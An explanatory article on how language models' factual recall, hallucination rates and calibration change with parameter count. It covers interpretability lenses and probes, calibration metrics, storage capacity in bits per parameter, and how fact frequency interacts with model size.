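# How factual recall and calibration in large language models change with parameter count

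## How are recall, calibration and model size measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until these probabilities fit a very large body of writing. Much of that writing states facts, and the trained network can reproduce many of them without a search engine or supplied document, which is called factual recall. The network also produces false statements just as fluently. A false factual statement that a model presents as true is called a hallucination.

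Larger models recall more facts, but it is much less clear whether they hallucinate less or whether their confidence better predicts when they are right. The answers depend partly on which quantity a study measures. Other studies look inside networks to find where a fact appears or is lost on the way to the output. Most of these use models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest current models have trillions, so findings about layers should be reported with the model's size.

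### Parameters, width and depth

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have most of their parameters in a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

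Extra depth adds parameters because each new layer brings its own weights. Extra width enlarges the matrices inside every layer, on both sides at once. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, work out the total for the standard design. With width $d$, the attention matrices of one layer hold about $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward matrices about $8d^2$, so a model of $L$ layers has roughly

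$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

parameters. Doubling the depth doubles $N$; doubling the width quadruples it. Two of Meta's open models, whose dimensions Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, tabulates, make a convenient example. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers of width 2,048, and LLaMA-2 13B has 40 layers of width 5,120. Depth and width both grow by a factor of 2.5, which the formula turns into about 15.6 times as many parameters, from 0.8 billion to 12.6 billion. These are estimates, since newer designs depart somewhat from the proportions that the formula assumes.

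The formula also leaves out the embedding tables, which hold a vector for every token in the vocabulary and can account for most of a small model's parameters. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced a suite of open models, also called Pythia, for research on scaling. The smallest nominally has 70 million parameters, but only 19 million are outside the embedding tables. The largest nominally has 12 billion, with 11.3 billion outside them. Whether embeddings are counted can change the shape of a curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that models of different depths fell on a single trend only after they excluded the embeddings.

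A model's depth and width can vary independently. In the same experiments, a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the prediction loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts text on average, so this result does not establish that shape matters as little for factual recall, let alone for how the work is spread over layers. In practice, developers mostly keep the ratio of depth to width roughly steady, but *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) points out that existing theory cannot justify this as the best use of computing power. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a later generation, lists 32 layers of width 4,096 at 8 billion parameters, 80 of width 8,192 at 70 billion and 126 of width 16,384 at 405 billion. Comparing the smallest with the largest changes both dimensions at once, so it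 cannot show which one caused a difference. Pythia is useful here because its larger models are not always deeper, with 24 layers at 410 million parameters and only 16 at 1 billion.

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare layers by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 8 of 16 and layer 20 of 40 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

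All the models above are dense, which means they use every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers with many parallel ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their results. As *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains, the model's total parameters, which it stores, therefore differ from its active parameters, which it uses on a given token. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, stores 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion, running 16 of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

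Models with the same total parameter count can also have quite different architectures. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.01 billion parameters each. The dense model has 18 layers of width 1,536, while the mixture-of-experts model has 9 layers of width 768 and 302 million active parameters.

### From a question to an answer

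Take the question "In which city was Marie Curie born?" and suppose, to keep things simple, that the model replies with the city alone and that "Warsaw" is a single token. The network looks up a starting vector for each token of the question. Every layer then adds something to these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

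$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where MLP is the feed-forward network and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer will appear, the starting vector contains nothing about Curie. Attention brings that information over from the positions of the name, and feed-forward networks often do the work of retrieving the stored fact. After the last layer an output matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Say "Warsaw" receives 0.7 and "Paris", where Curie worked, 0.2. A program that always picks the likeliest token prints "Warsaw". One that draws at random according to the probabilities will sometimes print "Paris".

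The vector keeps the same length throughout, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step early. That is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its output step. On the Curie question in a 40-layer model the lens might give gibberish at layer 10, "Paris" at layer 25 and "Warsaw" from layer 32 on. It is tempting to read such a series as a record of the network changing its answer.

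The lens relies on middle layers already encoding information in the format that the output step uses, and often they do not. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens was systematically biased towards some words. Its average word frequencies differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Since the lens works well on some models and badly on others, an answer that appears at an earlier layer in a large model than in a small one may mean only that the large model's vectors take on the output format sooner.

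Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a correction at each layer, consisting of a matrix and a constant, trained to make that layer's reading match the model's final output. On the Pythia models and the closely related GPT-NeoX-20B, it predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth, and its readings varied less from model to model. Because of this training, however, the tuned lens can show a conclusion before the network has finished computing it, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can hide intermediate steps. If the model is about to answer wrongly, the tuned lens may show the wrong answer too early for the same reason.

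Either lens shows what can be decoded from a vector, which may differ from what later layers use. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the two ways they can differ: later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and they may rely on information that never ranks high. A lens also reads single tokens, so for a city whose name takes three tokens, it shows only the first fragment, which other names may share.

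A linear probe tests whether the vector predicts one specific property, such as whether the model will answer correctly. Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 birthplace questions, records the vector $h$ at layer 20 for each, and labels each question by whether the model then answered correctly. The probe is a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, fitted so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for questions the model gets right and low for the others. If the probe also sorts new questions well, layer 20 contains information that predicts correctness.

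A high probe score does not by itself show what the probe detected. Models tend to do better on famous people, so a probe that detected only fame would score well without detecting anything about the answer itself. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that researchers have interpreted high probe scores in several ways, including as evidence of the representation's quality and of how easily information can be extracted from it. A probe may also succeed by fitting chance patterns in its training examples. To check for this, researchers fit a second probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first one's. This check matters more than usual when comparing models of different sizes, because a probe on LLaMA-2 13B has 5,120 weights to fit, while one on Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048, and the extra weights alone could raise the score.

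Even when a probe finds information that is really in the vector, later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a test for this called amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the probe's direction from the vector and check whether the output changes. A change is evidence that the network used the information, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. A low probe score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear rule cannot detect.

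### Recall, errors and abstention

To measure recall from the outside, an evaluator asks questions with short, checkable answers and withholds search and documents. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use 6,000 such questions, on subjects from law to software engineering, and instruct the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last of these is abstention: declining to answer, or replying "I don't know". With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the four counts,

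$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{i}{c+p+i+a},$$

$$\text{conditional hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The conditional hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Jackson and colleagues call the conditional rate the hallucination rate, while other authors use that term for the error rate.

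The error rate and the conditional hallucination rate can move in opposite directions, so whether a larger model hallucinates less can depend on which measure is used. For example, a small model might answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, get 35 wrong and abstain on 35, for an error rate of 35% and a conditional hallucination rate of 50%. A larger model might answer 70 correctly, get 24 wrong and abstain on 6, for an error rate of 24% and a conditional rate of 80%. The larger model gives fewer wrong answers overall, but it abstains much less often on the questions it does not answer correctly.

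A model can also achieve a low conditional rate by abstaining, and one that abstains on every question scores zero. Jackson and colleagues therefore report a combined index, $100\,(c-i)/(c+p+i+a)$, which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Abstention also affects measured recall, because accuracy on a test that permits it can understate how many facts the weights store. A model that declines to name Curie's birthplace may well have ranked "Warsaw" first if the prompt had required an answer.

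### Confidence and calibration

The 0.7 on "Warsaw" is a token probability, which is one measure of confidence. For a longer answer, researchers usually multiply the probabilities of its tokens, often correcting for length so that long answers don't look doubtful just because they are long. Another measure is stated confidence, a probability such as "80%" that the model writes out when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that the two measures are not interchangeable and that a model can be well calibrated on either one but not the other. Token probability has a particular weakness on open questions because it is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw".

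Results also depend on which version of a model someone tests. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer, which can change its confidence without adding parameters.

A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

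$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are right. The model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Because all the answers fall into one bin, the ECE equals that gap, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

If every confidence is set to 60% instead, the ECE drops to zero and the model is perfectly calibrated on these answers. But the 60 right answers and the 40 wrong ones all have the same confidence, so a user can't tell which ones to check. The model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of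 these bets won, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the right answer always has the higher confidence.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_j$ and the outcome $y_j$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (\hat p_j - y_j)^2.$$

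A lower Brier score is better. In the first example, the score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. The table adds two more invented models that also answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Its ECE values are calculated with ten equal bins.

| Confidence on the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
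| 99% on the 60 right, 95% on the 40 wrong | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row has very poor calibration but perfect discrimination. Anyone who knew to set the confidence threshold at 97% could discard every wrong answer and keep every correct one. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three measures together because of cases like this.

ECE needs care when comparing models of different sizes, since it can fall merely because accuracy rises. Suppose a small model and a large one both assign 90% confidence to every answer, and the small one is right 60% of the time and the large one 85%. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.05, although confidence is the same and AUROC is 0.5 for both. ECE also depends on how the analyst sets the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize papers for rarely justifying that choice.

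### Comparing one size with another

If a 70-billion-parameter model from one developer does better than a 7-billion-parameter model from another, the reason may be size, but the two also differ in training data, amount of training and post-training. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had identical recall of 38.8%, but Llama gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions and Gemma to 59%, because Llama abstained far more. If the two were plotted on one line by parameter count, it would look as if an extra billion parameters nearly doubled the hallucination rate.

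Comparing models within a family removes much of this. Pythia comes closest to a controlled experiment. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public data in the same order, with about 300 billion tokens for each model. When recall differs between two Pythia models, differences in training data cannot be the reason. The control is imperfect because larger models used lower learning rates and saw less data per parameter, about 25 tokens for the largest model compared with 4,300 for the smallest.

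Models that share only a brand name are much less comparable. The Llama pair above, at 1 and 13 billion parameters, comes from different generations, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to more training. Even models in a single release can be trained differently. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers post-trained the dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by distillation, which in its second phase pushes a small model's token probabilities towards those of a 32- or 235-billion-parameter teacher. The 14-billion model's confidence is therefore partly copied from a larger model, so comparing it with the 32-billion model mixes the effects of size and distillation. Base models avoid this problem, but the tightly controlled Pythia series ends at 12 billion parameters, and the evidence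 above that size comes from families that may differ in more than parameter count.

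## How much factual knowledge can a parameter hold?

The training text of a real model contains an unknown number of facts, each repeated an unknown number of times. Researchers therefore cannot measure how much the model's weights could hold, even with a well-controlled suite such as Pythia. Some instead train small models from scratch on invented data whose information content they know exactly, and most of them report the result in bits per parameter. One bit is enough to specify one of two equally likely options, and specifying one of 12 equally likely birth months takes $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits.

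### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, drew the names of imaginary people from 160 million possibilities and gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. They then used sentence templates to turn these into short biographies. The six attributes have about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ possible combinations, so each person's combination carries 47.6 bits of information. Since the attributes are random and independent, a model cannot infer one from another and has to store them all.

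To count what a trained model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li look only at the tokens that carry facts and ignore the wording around them. Let $\ell_{\text{attr}}$ be the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model assigns to a person's true attributes, and $\ell_{\text{name}}$ the same for the name at the start of a biography. For $K$ people, $N$ parameters, $A$ possible names and $S$ possible attribute combinations, the capacity ratio is

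$$R = \frac{K\,\bigl[(\log_2 A - \ell_{\text{name}}) + (\log_2 S - \ell_{\text{attr}})\bigr]}{N}.$$

A model that guesses attributes at random scores zero, and one that has learned them all scores the full 47.6 bits per person. Names add only $\log_2 160 \approx 7.3$ bits per person, because with a million people, even a perfect model can assign each name a probability of only one in a million. The dataset therefore comes to about 55 million bits.

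Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters, presenting each fact 1,000 times (1,000 "exposures"), in any wording. At every size, the best models stored at least 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held across depths and widths, except that models with a single layer stored slightly less. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the million biographies takes about 27.5 million parameters.

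With only 100 exposures to each fact, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and architecture mattered more. After 1,000 exposures, Llama and Mistral designs stored about as much as GPT-2. So did a GPT-2 without any feed-forward networks, which shows that attention weights can store facts too. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the Llama design and more than 1.5 times as much as the version without feed-forward networks. A mixture-of-experts model that used 8.8% of its parameters on each token stored only 1.3 times less per total parameter than a dense model after 1,000 exposures, so storage depends much more on how many parameters a model has than on how many it uses at once.

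Quantization rounds each weight to fewer bits, usually to save memory. Rounding to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that good 4-bit models would also need low precision during training. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) confirmed this on biographies with a 27-million-parameter model. The model stored 1.72 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. Rounding it to 4 bits after training left at most 0.17, while a model trained with 4-bit weights from the start stored 1.00, or 1.23 with a better learning-rate schedule.

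The largest losses came from junk data. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of another 100 million people, each of whom appeared too rarely to be learned. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, capacity for them was 20 times lower than without the junk. When the same share of text instead repeated the biographies of 1,000 people, capacity did not fall. Marking the useful texts with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

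### Random strings

On ordinary text, a model can predict a passage well without having stored it. If it completes "What is 2 to the power of 100?" correctly, it may have memorized the answer or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by means of a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data. If the trained model assigns probability $p(x)$ to a text $x$ and the reference assigns $q(x)$, the trained model has memorized

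$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

bits of it. This is the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the best encoding of $x$ beyond what the reference already achieves.

The number of bits needed to encode a random string without a trained model is known exactly, because the string has no patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. If a trained model can encode a string in 100 bits, it has stored the other 604. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters at 16-bit precision had a capacity of 3.65 bits per parameter, for a total of about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 complete strings. The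 figure of about 3.6 comes from the trend across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These are lower bounds, since a model might store more with better training. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to a 2.2-million-parameter model and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also froze the model and trained small sets of added weights. These stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, and about 1.5 times as much when they modified the feed-forward networks as when they modified attention.

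On real text, the number of memorized bits is not the same as the number of facts a model can recall. Morris and colleagues measure memorization against a reference model trained on more data, which will usually predict a widely repeated fact such as Curie's birthplace. The fact therefore hardly counts as memorized, even though the smaller model being measured has it in its weights.

### Whole facts

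*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures capacity in facts instead of bits. Each fact is a triple of key, attribute and value, such as (SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk). Most of the triples came from a real table of 10 million companies. A model has memorized a triple if it produces the exact value when given the key and attribute. Its capacity is the size of the largest set of triples for which it can get 95% of the values right.

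For a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, capacity grew linearly with size. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million parameters outside the embeddings also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. With more epochs $E$, capacity approached a ceiling $C^*$:

$$C(E) = C^* - a\,e^{-bE},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The models came close to the ceiling at about 1,000 epochs, and below 35 they memorized almost nothing to this standard.

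Lu and colleagues found the same linear relationship for triples from Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion of them. Their best-known estimate, extrapolated from this relationship, is that storing all of Wikidata in 100 epochs would take about 1,000 billion non-embedding parameters, or 67 per triple. That is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model they trained, which had 308 million such parameters. The estimate also depends on the 100 epochs, and by their formula longer training would reduce the number of parameters needed.

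### Why the figures differ

Lu and colleagues' models need 67 parameters to store a single triple. At 1 bit per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures, 67 parameters could hold 67 bits, more than all six attributes of an invented person require. Some Wikidata values are long strings, which may account for part of the gap, but scoring also matters. By Allen-Zhu and Li's count, a model that gives the right birth month a probability of one half has stored 2.6 of the 3.6 bits, while an exact-match test gives it either full credit or none.

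Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also used an all-or-nothing test. They trained models on random 100-bit sequences, some far more frequent than others, and counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Capacity again grew linearly with size, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for very small transformers that memorized random labels, although its capacity experiments follow the method of Morris and colleagues. The task can therefore change the figure even when the counting method stays the same.

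| Study | Material | What counts as stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Probability given to true names and attributes | About 2 bits per parameter |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Compression of every token | About 3.6 bits per parameter |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences | Sequences with 90% of bits right | 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter |
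| Lu and colleagues | Company records, Wikidata | Exact values, for 95% of the set | About 67 parameters per Wikidata triple at 100 epochs |

Different counting methods can give different results even for the same model. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained a 27-million-parameter model in which most weights could take only three values. It stored 0.34 bits per parameter by Allen-Zhu and Li's method and 0.56 by a version of Morris and colleagues' method.

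Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that the number of facts a model can store grows linearly with its parameter count. They argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They trained with up to 40,000 exposures, searched thoroughly for good settings, and looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorize a set of random triples perfectly. The width needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. A model with 4,617 non-embedding parameters memorized 49,920 facts.

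Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits for each of the 4,617 parameters, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must be in the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the table grew with the dataset until it held 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also found that embeddings matter. Its models could memorize 16 relations at a width of 128 with trainable embeddings but needed a width of 512 with frozen random ones. A released language model has a fixed vocabulary and cannot add a vector for each new entity, so the logarithmic result does not mean that it could store vastly more facts with little extra width.

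### A budget for 7 billion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though they base this on word counts and a judgment about how much knowledge the words contain. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 500 million parameters.

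Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that storing an institution's exact founding year takes about 9 bits, even when the plausible era is known to be the roughly 500 years from 1500 to 2025. At that rate, 14 billion bits could hold almost 1.6 billion founding years. A real model would recall far fewer, partly because it also needs to store each institution's name, and a name took 7.3 bits in the example with a million people. A real model's weights also have to support grammar, reasoning and everything else it does, while the models in these experiments had to do little besides memorize.

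The budget also assumes 1,000 exposures per fact. At 100 exposures, it falls to 7 billion bits. If seven-eighths of the text were junk of the kind Allen-Zhu and Li used, it would fall by another factor of 20, to 350 million bits, or about 39 million founding years. No one has measured this at 7 billion parameters, and the number of exposures a model needs is not fixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorize new sequences faster after practice on others. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, eventually learned some 100-bit sequences from a single exposure.

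A model sometimes uses capacity more than once to store the same fact. When Lu and colleagues trained a 41-million-parameter model on facts in both directions, from company to legal representative and back, the reversed facts took up as much capacity as unrelated ones. So did facts that the model could have derived from others, such as the difference between two founding dates. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports that the same invented facts competed for capacity when they appeared both as biographies and as question-answer pairs. Rewording seems to use much less extra capacity, since Allen-Zhu and Li still measured nearly 2 bits per parameter when each biography came in 40 versions.

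Finally, a model can store partial information about many facts. A model that narrows a founding year from 500 candidates to 50 has stored 3.3 bits about it but will still usually give the wrong year. Two models that each store 14 billion bits could therefore differ widely in how many questions they answer correctly.

### Which facts, and can the model retrieve them?

A total in bits doesn't show which facts a model has stored. Nguyen and colleagues' models memorized sequences roughly in order of frequency. Lu and colleagues' models were also more likely to memorize frequent facts, and facts learned later overwrote earlier ones. Rare facts are at a disadvantage because they appear few times, with long gaps in which other material can displace them. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequency matters in released models too, and suggests that facts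 interfere because they share a limited number of dimensions (superposition).

A model may also store a fact without being able to use it to answer an ordinary question. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training their models further on questions about half of the invented people and then asking about the other half. Models that had seen each biography in many wordings could answer with most of what they had stored, and only those right at their capacity limit lost accuracy, by a factor of 1.2. Models that had seen each biography in a single fixed wording still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that almost none of the knowledge stored this way could be used to answer questions. Such a model can complete the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on" with the right date and still fail when asked for her birthday.

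## How does recall depend on model size and on how often a fact appears?

Small models trained on invented facts tend to memorize the frequent ones first. To test whether released models do the same, researchers must estimate how often each fact appears in the training text. Two groups did this in late 2022 and formed different impressions of how much a larger model helps with rare facts.

### Rare facts and little-known subjects

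Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that the number of training documents relevant to a question predicts a model's accuracy on it well. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" This count is rough. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, it was also more than four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version.

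Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a large web dataset and once on the same dataset without the documents relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the data). The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did poorly on questions that had few. Seeing a fact more often therefore seems to improve recall, at least in a model of this size.

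For facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size. The slope was so shallow that Kandpal and colleagues, extending the line, estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters, though their introduction gives $10^{15}$ as an example of what competitive accuracy would need. Neither figure is much use as a forecast, because even the lower one is thousands of times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

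Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used popularity instead, measured by the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject. They tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-3, on 14,000 questions they generated from Wikidata. Overall accuracy rose with size, to 25% for a 20-billion-parameter model and 35% for GPT-3. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy rose only slightly, from 15% at 6 billion parameters to 16% at 20 billion and 19% for GPT-3. They concluded that scaling mainly helps with popular facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues called scaling highly beneficial for rare ones.

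Guessing accounts for some of this. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and a model that always answers "red" when asked for a colour will sometimes be right. On questions about countries, accuracy was high and hardly depended on popularity. If small models guess about as well as large ones, the 15% overstates what the smaller models had stored and makes the improvement from size look smaller than it was.

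### A formula with both variables

Smith and colleagues combined model size and frequency in one equation. They asked 38 models (counting variants separately) for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Health" to "Biometric voter registration". They used references because software can check each part. A service called SourceVerify looked up the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references in public indexes.

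A reference's score rises for each field that matches the record and falls for each that contradicts it, with the most weight on the title and identifier. A reference to a real article with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier scores 0.6. Smith and colleagues multiplied each reference's score by a relevance score of 1, 0.5 or 0 from another language model, then averaged the results into a quality score between 0 and 1. They estimated how well the training data covered a topic from $S$, the number of works on it in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly literature.

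For the 16 dense models in the main analysis, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\bigl(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $P$ is the parameter count, in billions to judge by the size of the last constant. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that stays between 0 and 1. The choice of curve comes from an argument about interference between stored facts, but Smith and colleagues say that their data fit the curve without ruling out others.

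For a 70-billion-parameter model and a topic with a million works, the sum in the brackets is 2.73 + 2.76 − 5.19 = 0.30, and its sigmoid is 0.57. The table gives the same calculation for other model sizes and for a topic with a thousand works.

| Parameters | 1,000,000 works | 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The 70-billion-parameter model does about as well on the narrow topic as the 8-billion-parameter model does on the broad one. In this formula, multiplying the number of parameters by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the number of works by about 1,650.

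The results in the table may also explain why the two groups in 2022 disagreed. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, quality rises nearly twice as much on the broad topic as on the narrow one. From 70 to 405 billion, the narrow topic gains slightly more, because the broad one is already on the flatter upper part of the curve. Someone who tested mostly small models would see scale helping with popular facts and conclude that rare ones were out of reach. This is only a plausible explanation, because a score for references is not comparable with accuracy on Mallen and colleagues' questions.

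The formula accounts for 60% of the variation across models and topics ($R^2$ = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. Averaged over all topics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored only 0.05. Even within one family, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. Individual models can therefore differ a great deal from the values in the table, which are averages.

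### From template to recall

Smith and colleagues divide the curve into three regimes. In the lowest, the floor, models recall hardly any references and fill in a template instead. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

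On the ramp, reference quality rises steadily with both model size and topic coverage. The share of references that SourceVerify fully verified rose from 30% for Llama 3.1 8B to 63% for the 70B model and 72% for the 405B model, while the share it could not verify fell from 42% to 18% and 13%. The rest were partly verified, including real papers cited with a wrong detail such as the year or a co-author. Models on the ramp often get part of a reference right and the rest wrong.

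Extra size barely raises scores once a model reaches the ceiling. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose sizes are undisclosed, scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Those closed models probably had not reached a real limit, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.85.

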